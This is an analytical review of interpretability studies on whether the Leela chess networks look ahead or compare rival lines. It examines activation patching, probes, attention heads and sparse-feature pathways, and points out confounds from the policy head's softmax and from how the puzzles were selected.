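The network relies on different heads in different types of position. Patching L12H12 lowers the log odds by 0.73 on average in puzzles of type 112, the largest effect of any head in the three-move groups. Two heads in layer 11 matter more in type 111, and no single head has a strong effect in types 122 and 123. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters mainly in longer lines, and more in those without a checkmate. Results from forced mates may therefore not apply to positions where the players compete for a pawn or a better endgame.

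The evidence becomes weak at the seventh move. Cruz's probes on 1123456 puzzles were less accurate for more distant moves. At the seventh move, they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network, and patching that move's target had a small effect. The abstract describes this as processing information up to seven moves ahead. That count includes the present move, so the seventh move is six turns away and is the player's fourth turn.

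The selection of puzzles may explain part of the decline. To find about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, Cruz included those where the small network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%, and did not require it to predict the reply. Leela had to give a probability of at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but not to the later ones. The network may therefore predict a different continuation from the one Lichess lists. If each of the six moves after the first independently matched the network's prediction 90% of the time, the whole line would match in 53% of puzzles. A probe trained to find Lichess's seventh move would then do badly even if the network looked that far ahead.

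### Why these experiments cannot rule search in or out

A network that searched a tree would also pass these tests. Suppose it searches three moves deep and scores a first move a by

score(a) = min over replies r of max over follow-ups b of v(a, r, b)

where v is the player's evaluation of the position after the three moves. The opponent chooses the reply that leaves the player worst off, and the player then chooses the best follow-up. In the selected puzzles there is one clear reply, r*, and one winning follow-up, b*. The formula therefore reduces to v(a, r*, b*), the value a network would compute if it followed only that line. Disrupting b* lowers the score in both cases, and a probe can find b* in both cases.

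Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares lines, and their results are not evidence that it doesn't. They required Leela to give every correct move a probability of at least 50%, which removed many positions where its probability was split between two candidate moves and a comparison would be most useful. They also recorded how much probability the correct move lost after patching, but not which move gained it. Each puzzle lists only one solution, so the probe also covers only one branch.

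Jenner says in the post that he strongly suspects Leela sometimes compares several lines, though his evidence is anecdotal. Cruz later tested positions with two good candidate moves.

### The missing effect of the opponent's replies

A game tree includes both players' moves, and a line is only as good as the player's position after the opponent's best reply. In the knight sacrifice, the rook gives mate on h4 because the black pawn has left the h-file to capture on g6. If Black could answer the knight differently, the rook move might achieve nothing. A network that represented only its own future moves could not evaluate whether the opponent's replies would defeat its plan.

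Interventions have found little evidence that the opponent's replies matter. In most of the selected puzzles, the reply lands on the first move's target square, so patching cannot separate their effects. Jenner and colleagues therefore checked the puzzles where the squares differ and found that the reply's square was not important. Cruz found no group of puzzles in which patching a separate square for the second or fourth move had a significant direct effect.

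Yet the activations do contain the opponent's replies. In 12345 puzzles, Cruz could use probes to read the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, which was generally best after layer 13. Some of this may come from the position itself, since probes on the random network also did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones. Jenner and colleagues also selected only puzzles where the small network could predict the first reply. Jenner mentions in his post a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the researchers never studied it systematically.

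Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the missing effect. The opponent's best reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network does not depend on a particular square to find it. Alternatively, removing that reply from the network's computation may not make the first move look worse. Suppose Black has two replies to a strong white move, one that leaves White with a 90% chance of winning and one that leaves White with 99%. If an intervention removes the first reply, a network that searches should raise its evaluation of White's move from 90% to 99%. The log odds of the correct move would not fall, even though the network had considered the reply.

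This second explanation suggests a different experiment, using tempting moves that fail because of a single reply. If researchers removed that reply from the activations and the network then chose the tempting move, that would be evidence that it uses the opponent's moves to reject its own. The explanation may also help explain the weak effect in 122 puzzles, where the opponent's reply and the player's capture share a square. Patching that square may disrupt both a threat and the answer to it, so the two errors partly cancel.

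Cruz suggests that the network may use the replies indirectly, in a way that patching doesn't capture. This fits the finding that in 12345 puzzles, the fourth move, which is the opponent's, is harder to read than the player's fifth. If the network worked strictly forward along a single line, it would need the fourth move to find the fifth. The fifth could be easier to read if the same follow-up works against several replies, or if the network finds the follow-up first and considers the reply later.

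To show that the network represents a tree, researchers would need positions with two sensible replies that call for different third moves. They could then test whether the network represents both third moves and connects each with the reply it answers. Jenner and colleagues excluded such positions by requiring a predictable reply, because they needed a single correct third move to look for.

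## Interventions on two rival lines in chess

In the comments on Jenner's post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, a reader suggested that a network that can follow one line of play may also be able to follow several, and asked whether anyone could find evidence that Leela considers several moves in parallel. Cruz looked for it in positions where the network divides its probability between two first moves. The abstract, unchanged in the version Cruz published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, presents the results as evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. The results support part of this claim. They suggest that the network uses information about the third move of both lines, but not that it compares where the lines lead.

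### Positions with two candidate moves

Cruz started with 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles and kept 609, about one in 6,700. A puzzle had to meet the following conditions:

- The solution is three moves long and does not end in checkmate. Cruz had noticed that the network behaves differently when a quick mate is likely, even if the mate is not its first choice.
- The network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
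- After either first move, the network gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one third move at least 70%.
- One of the two lines is the solution to the puzzle.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares, and no third move lands on the same square as the reply before it.
- The much weaker network that Jenner and colleagues used for filtering gives the solution less than 5%, but finds the opponent's reply easy to predict.

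Cruz found the later moves by running the network again on the positions that follow each first move. This provided a third move for the line that does not solve the puzzle, a move Lichess does not list. The extra runs only identify which squares to examine, and the experiment studies a single forward pass on the original position.

Cruz calls the two lines A and B. In the full results, A begins with the move to which the network gives the higher probability. The player's moves, the first and third in each line, end on squares 1A and 3A in line A and 1B and 3B in line B. These four squares all differ, so the lines cannot be the same two moves in opposite order. If they were, the first move of one line would be the third move of the other, and disrupting it would affect both.

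Activation patching also needs an altered board, and the same one had to work for both lines. Cruz applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues to each first move, so the alteration had to make both moves much less likely. This treats the two lines evenly, but it favours positions where the lines have something in common, such as a square that both attacks need, because only then can one extra pawn or one displaced piece spoil both. Two attacks on opposite sides of the board would rarely pass the filter.

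Cruz sorted the 609 puzzles by the squares involved and shows results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, 267 in total. The last group is labelled 123425, where the first three digits stand for the squares the pieces move to in line A and the last three for those in line B. The player moves to squares 1 and 3 in line A and to squares 4 and 5 in line B. The opponent's reply lands on square 2 in both.

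### What happened when Cruz disrupted one line

Cruz patched one square at a time and measured how the log odds of both first moves changed. Patching 1B consistently made A much more likely, and patching 1A did the same for B. Patching 3B often made A more likely, as patching 3A did for B. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line. Cruz attributes this mainly to the way the network divides its probability, and adds that in half to two thirds of the puzzles the two first moves were not equally likely to begin with. The effects of patching 1B and 3B seemed strongest in the groups with the most activity in L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's in many one-line puzzles.

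Cruz sees the effects of patching the first-move squares as a sign that the network considers its immediate alternatives. But the policy head scores move B from the activations on 1B, so patching that square late in the forward pass would lower B's score even in a network that never represents a future move.

The effects of disrupting 3A and 3B are more informative, because the policy head does not normally use either square to score the first moves. In his post, Jenner describes a network that follows one promising line and falls back on a safe-looking move if that line turns out badly. If the network followed only A and treated B as the safe alternative, disrupting 3B should have no more effect than disrupting any other square.

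The rise in A's log odds also suggests that the activations on 3B support B in particular. The altered board is bad for both lines, so if 3B only held information about a weakness that both exploit, patching it should hurt A about as much as B. A's log odds can rise only if the patch hurts the competing moves more than it hurts A, and B is by far the largest competitor in these positions.

### Why A rises when B falls

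Cruz interprets the rise in A's probability after a patch on 3B as evidence that the network considers the longer-term consequences of the alternative move. However, probabilities sum to one, so lowering B's probability would also raise A's in a network that had never considered A's consequences.

If s(m) is the policy head's raw score for a legal move m, before the conversion into probabilities, then

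log odds of A = s(A) − ln Σ exp(s(m)), summed over every legal move m except A

The second term falls when B's score falls, so A's log odds rise even if s(A) stays the same. Suppose the network gives A and B 45% each and the other moves 10% in total. The table compares a patch that lowers B's raw score by 1 with one that also raises A's by 0.5.

| | A | B | All other moves | Log odds of A | A divided by all others |
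|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 45% | 45% | 10% | −0.20 | 4.5 |
| B's score falls by 1 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 0.53 | 4.5 |
| B's score falls by 1, A's rises by 0.5 | 74% | 16% | 10% | 1.03 | 7.4 |

In the second row, A's log odds have risen by 0.73 although nothing about A has changed. More generally, if B's score falls by d, the rise in A's log odds is

−ln(1 − q + q · exp(−d)), where q = p(B) / (1 − p(A))

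Here q is the fraction of the probability not assigned to A that goes to B. In the example q is 0.82, and even a patch that eliminated B would raise A's log odds by only 1.7. If A and B had 30% each, the lowest values Cruz allowed, q would be 0.43 and a fall of 1 in B's score would raise A's log odds by 0.32. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the network divided its probability before the patch, and that division varies from puzzle to puzzle.

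Two measurements avoid the problem. One is the raw score of A, which researchers need to compare with the scores of unrelated moves because adding the same amount to every raw score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The other is the ratio in the last column, the probability of A divided by the combined probability of all moves other than A and B. Cruz reports neither, only the average change in log odds for each of the two first moves.

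Anyone with the results for each puzzle could find out without repeating the experiment. In any single position, the log odds of A and B give their probabilities, and the remaining probability belongs to the other moves, so the ratio could be calculated before and after every patch. The averages are not enough, because the formula is not linear and q differs between puzzles.

An unchanged ratio would be compatible with internal search. A network could follow both lines, score each first move by the position it leads to, and compare the lines only when it converts the scores into probabilities. Disrupting B's third move would then leave A's raw score unchanged. The ratio shows only whether the rise in A provides evidence beyond the fall in B. If it doesn't, the evidence that the network looks ahead along two lines consists of B's loss when 3B is disrupted and A's loss when 3A is disrupted.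 Even these losses would show only that information on the third squares affects the scores, not that the network has evaluated the final positions.

### Two lines in every position, or one line in each

The averages also don't show whether the network uses both third moves in the same position. Suppose it follows only line A in half of the puzzles and only line B in the other half. Suppose also that patching the third square of the line it follows lowers the score of that line's first move by 1, and that patching the other third square does nothing. With the probabilities from the table, patching 3A would lower A's log odds by 0.5 on average, and patching 3B would raise them by 0.36. These averages would suggest that the network follows both lines, even though it follows only one in each puzzle.

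To test whether the network follows one line per position or both, researchers would have to plot the two effects against each other, with one point per puzzle. If it follows one line, puzzles with a large effect on one third square should show almost none on the other. If it follows both, many puzzles should show two substantial effects. The shaded bands in Cruz's plots don't help, since they show the uncertainty of the average rather than the spread across puzzles. The effects probably vary from puzzle to puzzle, since they also differ widely between one-line puzzles.

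The averages are less certain in small groups. Jenner and colleagues measured their average effect of 1.88 on about 22,500 puzzles and give an uncertainty of 0.04, which is two standard errors. If the effects varied as much between Cruz's puzzles, the corresponding uncertainty would be about 0.6 in the group of 111 and 1.0 in the group of 36. Cruz's effects probably vary less, since they are smaller. Still, Cruz required at least 50 puzzles per group in the rest of the paper for reliability, and two of the four groups here have fewer.

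### Positions selected for indecision

Cruz describes A and B as about equally good, but only one move in a Lichess puzzle preserves the advantage. One of the two lines is the solution, so the first move of the other is a mistake. If the network had followed both lines correctly and compared the results, it would normally have given the solution most of the probability, and the requirement of 30% for each move would have excluded the puzzle. The 609 puzzles are therefore mainly those in which the network did not compare the lines, compared them incorrectly, or gave the result too little weight.

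This selection could make the network appear to search less or more than it does. The network might compare lines successfully in thousands of puzzles that Cruz had to exclude. It might also keep a second line only until the first looks better, in which case two lines would be visible mostly in undecided positions. Including puzzles where the network gives one move 80% and another 15% would show whether the third move of the less likely line still matters.

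The network's choice is also easy to change when it is undecided. Cruz mentions in the introduction that disrupting the squares of one line often leads the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it looks ahead. But if A has 48% and B has 42%, lowering A's raw score by 0.14 is enough to put B first. That is a small fraction of the average effect in the one-line puzzles. Almost any disturbance that affects A more than B will therefore cause a switch in an undecided position, so a switch is evidence of look-ahead only if patching comparable squares rarely causes one.

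### What else the third square could hold

These lines end after three moves without checkmate, so in many of them the third move probably captures something. In that case 3B already holds a piece that B threatens, for example an undefended rook. A network could have learned that attacking an undefended rook is usually good and raised B's score for that reason, without representing the capture as a future move. Patching 3B would interfere with the information that the rook is undefended, so B's score would fall.

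One control would be to patch the square of another undefended piece of the same value that neither line captures. If this hurts B much less, the effect depends on the connection between B and the piece it attacks. That result would not rule out the more elaborate pattern recognition that a reader described in the discussion with Jenner, in which the network has learned whole combinations together with the squares on which they depend. The network could have one such pattern for each candidate move, each depending on its own third square.

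Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

A probe could add evidence that patching can't provide. Jenner and colleagues trained one that predicts the third move's target square from that of the first. Researchers could run it on Cruz's positions, once with 1A and once with 1B. If it predicted 3A for 1A and 3B for 1B, the activations would contain both continuations and the connection between each and its first move. If it predicted 3A both times, that would suggest that the network represents only the more likely line, or that the probe simply predicts the most conspicuous square. Cruz used patching and ablation on the two-line positions, but no probes.

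### One attention head with two lines

Cruz also examined L12H12 in the two-line positions by zeroing individual attention weights. The head mainly carried information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B. Zeroing the weights between the lines, from 3A to 1B or from 3B to 1A, had no significant effect. Cruz concludes that the network processes the two lines independently.

This is the paper's most direct sign that the network handles both lines in parallel, because one attention head operates within a single layer. But these results are also averages, so the head might carry information for A in some positions and for B in others.

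Cruz found that L12H12 favours the line that solves the puzzle even when the network ranks the other first move higher, as long as the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved. In these puzzles the network transfers look-ahead information about a line it does not choose, which is harder to explain if it follows only its preferred line. It apparently represents part of the correct line but gives it too little weight.

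If the lines stay separate in layer 12, the network could still compare them in the last layers or when it converts scores into probabilities. The separation does count against one possible mechanism, in which the head sends the result of one line to the first square of the other to lower its score.

### Positions with two checkmates

Cruz excluded checkmates from the main experiment but wanted to know how L12H12 behaves when the network's top two moves both force mate on the third move. In the type of combination the head responds to best, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player mates on another square. None of the four million Lichess puzzles had two solutions of this kind, so Cruz built positions by hand.

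In one position, the first line begins with a move to f7 and ends with mate on g8, and the second begins with a move to d7 and ends with mate on c8. The network chose neither line, but attention head L12H12 still attended mainly, if weakly, to their squares. After Cruz changed the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, the network preferred the mating lines, and the head connected their squares much more strongly.

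In these positions the head also linked the third square of each line to the first square of the other, which it hardly did in the main experiment. Cruz suggests that this reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. But the head may be unable to distinguish which mate belongs to which sacrifice. If f7 and d7 both hold information about a sacrifice, and g8 and c8 both hold information about a mate, the head could link all four pairs of squares. Leela also calculates part of every attention weight with a component called smolgen, which, according to Jenner and colleagues, uses activations from the whole board. A link between two squares may therefore depend on something elsewhere on the board.

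Zeroing a cross-link could help decide between the two explanations. If the link from g8 to d7 carries information about the rival line to the second line, removing it should make the move to d7 more likely. If the head is failing to distinguish the two mates, the link supports the move to d7 with the wrong mate, and removing it should make that move less likely.

Either way, the positions are unusual, so we can't learn much from them about how the network normally treats two good lines. Cruz notes that they may be so rare in real games that the network never saw anything similar in training, and that it sometimes misses the mate even in fairly simple ones.

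Cruz also found ten puzzles in which the first two moves are the same but two different third moves give mate. In the puzzle with the strongest effect, both third-move squares supported the first move, although the contribution of head L12H12 was limited. If the network scored its first move using only the best follow-up, a second mate would not add to that move's score. The result seems more consistent with the network adding up reasons for a move, but it comes from one puzzle and one head.

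### When either of two moves wins

In an informal trial that Jenner described to Filan, researchers studied the same problem through the value head. They set up a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a mating attack. The network's evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of these moves, but when they intervened on both, it fell by more than the two separate effects would suggest. Jenner thought the evaluation had the structure of a logical "or", or of a maximum.

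A network that takes the maximum over lines would produce this result. Suppose it rates each mating line at 4 in log odds, a 98% chance of winning, and the best remaining move at −1, a 27% chance. The table compares this network with one that starts at −1 and adds 2.5 for each attacking feature it detects on the board.

| Disrupted | Network that takes the better line | Network that adds two features |
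|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) |
| Line A | 4 (98%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| Line B | 4 (98%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| Both lines | −1 (27%) | −1 (27%) |

In percentages, the network that adds features would also seem to match Jenner's description, but in log odds its losses simply add up. A single number captures the difference. If L is the evaluation in log odds,

interaction = L(nothing disrupted) − L(A disrupted) − L(B disrupted) + L(both disrupted)

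For the network that adds features, the interaction is 4 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 0. For the network that takes the better line, it is 4 − 4 − 4 − 1 = −5. Jenner did not give figures for the trial, so we cannot tell which column its results resemble more.

Even a strongly negative interaction would not prove that the network looks ahead. It could recognise two kinds of attack from the pattern on the board and rate a position as won if it finds either. Jenner also mentioned that the two lines became very similar after the first move. The network may therefore have registered two ways to begin one attack, a simpler task than following two separate lines.

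### What a proper test needs

A convincing version of the trial would use the player's third moves. Both first moves should be strong, every other move should be clearly worse, and the four target squares should differ, as in Cruz's experiment. Researchers could then disrupt the third-move target square of one line (3A), of the other (3B), or both, and repeat the test with a decoy square replacing one of them. If 3A and the decoy interact as strongly as 3A and 3B, the collapse only shows that the network tolerates one disturbance better than two.

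The two lines should also differ in strength, and neither should be a forced win. A network that takes the maximum would then give a different evaluation depending on which line remained, whereas one that only detects whether a strong move exists would give the same evaluation in both cases. The policy head provides a second check, because disrupting the better line should make the network choose the first move of the other. Positions with two equally good mates can't provide this check, because the network's choice between them would be arbitrary.

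The usual procedure of disrupting one square at a time can miss such a structure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with a component C that is active if either A or B is active. Replacing either A or B alone with its value from the altered input has no effect, because the other keeps C active. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. The solution is to also run the network on the altered input and restore one activation from the original, since restoring either A or B is enough to activate C.

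In chess, the researcher would start from a board on which one small change has spoiled both lines, then restore the original activations of 3A or 3B. If the network takes the better of the two lines, and the lines are equally good, restoring either should bring back most of the evaluation, provided that the square's activations contain the information the network needs about that line. Boards on which only one line fails would also help. Before patching, researchers could check that the network still rates those positions as good. If it doesn't, it is not treating the remaining line as sufficient, and there is no maximum over the two lines to look for.

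The main obstacle is finding enough positions. Jenner said the trial never became a proper experiment because the researchers weren't sure how to test the idea rigorously across many puzzles, and because finding suitable ones automatically is not easy. Filan wondered whether Lichess had a tag for puzzles with two solutions, but Jenner thought the tags mostly described geometric motifs. The puzzle collection is a poor source in any case, because Lichess selects positions with one winning move. Researchers could instead use Stockfish to search ordinary games for positions with two strong moves that lead to different follow-ups, then use Cruz's thresholds to keep those in which the network predicts both lines.

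## Tracing a separate pathway for each candidate move

Patching a square requires a guess about where the network stores a future move, but the method Lin and colleagues published in April 2026 does not. They split the computation of BT4, the later and larger Leela network, into about half a million features and measure which features matter for each candidate move. Two candidate moves depend mostly on different features, from which Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about the moves in parallel. However, much of this separation could follow from the way the policy head scores moves. A network can also treat two first moves separately without considering what follows either one.

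### Replacing the layers with sparse features

BT4 represents each square with 1,024 numbers, but many more facts than that could matter about a square. The network therefore stores facts as overlapping patterns in the same numbers, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron is part of many unrelated patterns, so it rarely has a clear meaning.

A transcoder is a tool for separating these patterns. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied it to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers train the transcoder to turn the input of one feed-forward network into the same output, but allow it to use only a few of its units at a time:

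z = Top-K(W_E · x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D · z + b_D

Here x is the input on one square. The matrix W_E turns it into 16,384 activations, one per feature, and Top-K keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. W_D adds up what the remaining features contribute to the output, and b_E and b_D are learned constants. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recurring pattern. For example, one feature in BT4's first layer is active only on squares that hold an opposing knight.

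Attention needs a different tool, low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that one attention head often does several jobs and that several heads may share one job. About a quarter of the units they extracted from language models drew on more than one of the original heads. In BT4, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads of a layer with 16,384 very small ones, again with 30 active per square. Each moves a single number between squares. Its activation on square i is

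z_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j

where A_ij is the weight with which square i draws on square j, and v_j is the number the small head reads from square j. The separate terms of the sum show where the activation came from. If a feature on h7 gets nearly all of its activation from d3, where a bishop stands, it may be telling h7 that the bishop covers it.

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder and a Lorsa module for each of the 15 layers, using about 12.5 million positions from Lichess games. Three chess players rated how consistent the features were from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The researchers also wrote a rule for some of the labels and counted how often the rule held when the feature was active. For features that detect a piece, it usually held every time, but for tactical features it held less often. One feature is labelled "checkmate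 target" for the player's own queen or rook. Its rule required only that the piece could give check on that square, and 64.5% of the activations met it.

A component's label can be wrong even when causal evidence supports it. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, a post about another chess transformer, Maia-3, describes an attention head that investigators first thought detected knight forks. Using better-designed probes, they found that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

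### How well the features reproduce the network

In every module, the average reconstruction error is less than 30% of the size of the true output, and the features explain more than 60% of its variance. Reconstruction is least accurate in the Lorsa modules of the middle layers. This is a concern because in Jenner and colleagues' example of a knight sacrifice, the future rook move mattered most in the middle layers, although that was in a different network.

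These figures describe one module at a time. If all the replacements ran together, their errors could accumulate until the network chose different moves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a language model with all its feed-forward layers replaced agreed with the original's top prediction on only about half of the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a smaller model. Lin and colleagues don't report a test of BT4 with all the replacements running together.

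Every effect on a move is measured in BT4 itself, and the replacement modules only supply the features to remove. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the same arrangement in language models keeps the check partly independent of the replacement. If the replacement misrepresents the computation, the effects it predicts will tend not to appear in the original model.

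A more basic worry is that a replacement may reach the same output by a different method, as Olah (2025) illustrates in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one such failure in a toy model, where a computation of several steps appears as a sum of one-step computations. This would be serious for a study of look-ahead, but it arises with transcoders that write to many layers at once. Those of Lin and colleagues each write to a single layer, so they cannot fail in this particular way. However, the analysis still omits whatever the features fail to reconstruct, including any computation in that omitted part that the candidate moves share.

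### Building a pathway for one move

Lin and colleagues' procedure produces what they call a reasoning pathway, a graph of the features that matter for one move and their effects on one another. The general approach comes from *Circuit Tracing*, which drew similar graphs for a language model. For a move m, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the position through BT4 and list the active features. With 30 per square in each of 30 modules, there are up to 57,600.
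2. Run the network again with one feature suppressed. If h is the residual stream, a the feature's activation and w the direction in which it writes, replace h with h + α · a · w. Setting α to −1 removes exactly what the feature contributed.
3. Record the feature's effect on the move, Eff(f, m) = P(m) with the feature suppressed − P(m) in the normal run.
4. Repeat this for all active features and keep the most influential, 200 in the case study and 100 in the statistics.
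5. For each pair of remaining features, suppress the earlier one and record the relative change in the later one: Eff(f_i, f_j) = (new activation of f_j − old activation) / old activation.
6. Drop the links that change the later feature by less than 10%, and group features with related meanings.

For most features, the effect on the move's probability is nearly proportional to α, so the ranking should not depend much on how strongly the researchers suppress them. But the procedure tests features one at a time, so a feature may look unimportant because others still carry the same information.

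### A mate in one that the network ranks second

The main case study uses the position from the first section in which BT4 divides most of its probability among three moves. White's queen on h3 can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 (Qxh7+), but the network ranks this move second, behind a capture by the f6 pawn (fxg7+) and just ahead of the queen's capture on d7 (Qxd7). BT4 rarely makes such mistakes, and it found the mate in 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess.

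The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and no black piece can take it. The pathway for Qxh7+ contains features for both facts. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut this connection in all three, the move's probability fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. Stronger suppression (α = −2) lowered it to 0.7%, but this setting subtracts twice what the features contributed, so the network receives the opposite of the normal signal. The fall to 23.35% is therefore the better measure of how much BT4 relies on the three features.

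One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. For Black's rook on f7, it is active on g7 but not on h7, because the rook doesn't defend the h7 pawn. Lin and colleagues copied the activation to h7, as if the rook did defend it. The probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.32%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off. This is some evidence that the network takes a possible recapture into account, which the patching experiments had not found. But the feature appears in the first layer and encodes which squares a rook covers now, so the network could use it without representing the recapture as a move in a line.

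A control would help here, such as copying a different first-layer feature of the same strength to h7 in BT4. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, moving another chess transformer's activations along a direction for pinned pieces changed its evaluation. The study also tested a placebo direction for a broader concept, and its controls led to caveats about what the first result meant.

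According to Lin and colleagues, the mate ranks only second because of White's own pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate. In one run they removed the pawn from the board, and in another they suppressed the feature that marks it. The table gives each move's raw score, with its probability in brackets.

| Condition | Qxh7+ (mate) | fxg7+ | Qxd7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 2.04 (28.8%) | 2.26 (35.8%) | 1.95 (26.1%) |
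| g2 pawn removed from the board | 3.59 (91.7%) | −2.29 (0.26%) | −1.42 (0.61%) |
| Pawn's feature suppressed | 3.53 (90.6%) | −0.79 (1.20%) | −2.24 (0.28%) |

They argue that the pawn makes White's king and queen look safe, which leads the network to favour a cautious move. As evidence, suppressing the pawn feature weakens a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%, and that queen-exchange feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. Suppressing the pawn feature also shifts a feature for checks by the opponent's rook or queen from g2 to g7, which would make opening that square riskier.

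In tests, these links had much smaller effects than the pawn feature itself. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature with α = −2 raised Qxh7+ by 3.62% and Qxd7 by 2.03%. Suppressing the pawn feature raised Qxh7+ by 62 percentage points and nearly eliminated Qxd7, so the link's effect on Qxd7 is in the opposite direction from the pawn feature's. Copying the threat feature to g7 lowered fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%, whereas suppressing the pawn feature lowered it to 1.20%. Most of the pawn's influence must act through other pathways. The lower scores for the captures may also be correct once the pawn is gone, since White's king then has less cover.

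A single feature on one square can also strongly affect the raw scores of all three candidate moves. The probability of Qxh7+ would have risen to 64% if only its own score had changed, and to 72% if only the other two moves' scores had fallen. The three pathways therefore share at least one influential input, although Lin and colleagues say that disjoint features drive different candidate moves.

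The case study partly settles whether BT4 overlooked the mate. The "checkmate target" feature was active on h7, so the network had detected an attack there. But this feature also activates on squares where a check would not be mate, so its activity doesn't show that the network identified the move as checkmate.

### Three measures of separation

Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in a larger set of positions. They don't report how many positions these comparisons used. Path overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

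O(V₁, V₂) = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

where V₁ and V₂ are the 100 most influential features for each move. An overlap of 7% means that the sets have about 13 of their 100 features in common, because the shared features count only once in the denominator.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Approximate number shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (probabilities at least 80 points apart) | 1.63% | 3 |
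| Confused (at most 20 points apart) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features drawn at random | 0.17% | 0.3 |

The other two measures use the effects of features on one another. Path cohesion is the average effect within a pathway:

C_oh(V) = (1/|E|) · Σ Eff(f_i, f_j), summed over all pairs in V where f_i comes in an earlier layer than f_j

where |E| is the number of such pairs. Path coupling is the same kind of average, with one feature taken from each of two pathways:

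C_up(V₁, V₂) = mean of Eff(f_up, f_down) over pairs with one feature from V₁ and one from V₂

where f_up is whichever of the two the network computes first. In confident positions cohesion was 67.1% and coupling 1.8%, and cohesion was higher in the other groups as well. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 supports parallel reasoning across candidate moves.

An overlap of 7% is far below 100% but about 40 times what random draws would give, so whether it is low depends on the comparison. A more useful baseline would be the overlap between two sets that should match, such as the pathways for the same move before and after an irrelevant change to the board. If that overlap were only 30%, 7% between different moves would be weaker evidence that their pathways are separate.

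### Measuring separation with probabilities

The procedure ranks features by their effect on a move's probability, but Lin and colleagues don't state whether they ranked by the size of the effect or by how much a feature supports the move. If a position had only two legal moves, anything that lowered one move's probability would raise the other's by the same amount. Ranking by size would then give both moves the same set of features, while ranking by support would give them sets with nothing in common. The low overlaps suggest that they ranked by support, which makes it hard for a feature to enter both sets.

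A feature that supports both moves is also hard to detect when the two hold nearly all the probability. Suppose the network gives move A 90%, move B 8% and all other moves 2%. Removing a feature that adds 1 to B's raw score lowers B's probability by 4.9 percentage points. If the feature adds 1 to both A and B, removing it lowers B's probability by only 0.3 points, because A's score falls too. If the network is instead undecided, with A at 30%, B at 25% and the rest at 45%, the same two removals lower B's probability by 14.1 and 10.9 points. Shared features would therefore be detected in undecided positions and mostly missed in confident ones, even if the network shared its computation equally in both. This could produce the difference between 8.39% and 1.63%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to more exclusive features when the network is more confident.

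Noise is a further problem in confident positions. If the top two moves are at least 80 percentage points apart, the second has a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues say in their appendix that they mainly study moves above 25% because these are less affected by noise. More noise in the second move's set brings its overlap with the first move's set closer to chance. Ranking features by their effect on a move's raw score, relative to the scores of unrelated moves, would avoid most of these problems.

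Cohesion is high partly because of how the researchers chose the features. An early feature can influence a move only through later layers, so its effects are likely to appear in the later features that matter most for that move. Features on the same square also affect one another more directly than features on distant squares. A fair comparison would match pairs of features by layer and square.

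Low coupling is some evidence against BT4 following one line, storing the result and using it to evaluate another, because features of the first line should then affect features of the second. However, the average could stay low if only a few pairs of features were involved in the comparison. Two sets of 100 features form 10,000 pairs, so 50 pairs with an effect of 100% each would raise the average by only half a percentage point.

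### How much follows from the design of the policy head

The policy head scores each move from its start and end squares, so the score of Qxh7+ depends on h3 and h7, and the score of fxg7+ depends on f6 and g7. In the last layer, a feature on h7 cannot change the raw score of fxg7+. The late features for these two moves therefore have to be on different squares whatever the network computed earlier, and a network that only recognised patterns would show the same separation.

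The counting method may add to the apparent separation between pathways. Lin and colleagues identify each active feature by its number, layer and square. If they also use these labels to measure overlap, the same feature on g7 and h7 counts as two. A network could then use the same features to assess the captures on g7 and h7 and still appear to use entirely separate pathways.

Their own data fit this explanation. When the two moves start from the same square, as Qxh7+ and Qxd7 do, the overlap is nearly twice as high as in all positions. The researchers also measured how much of the total effect on a move comes from its own two squares:

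MCR = (E_source + E_target) / Σ_p E_p

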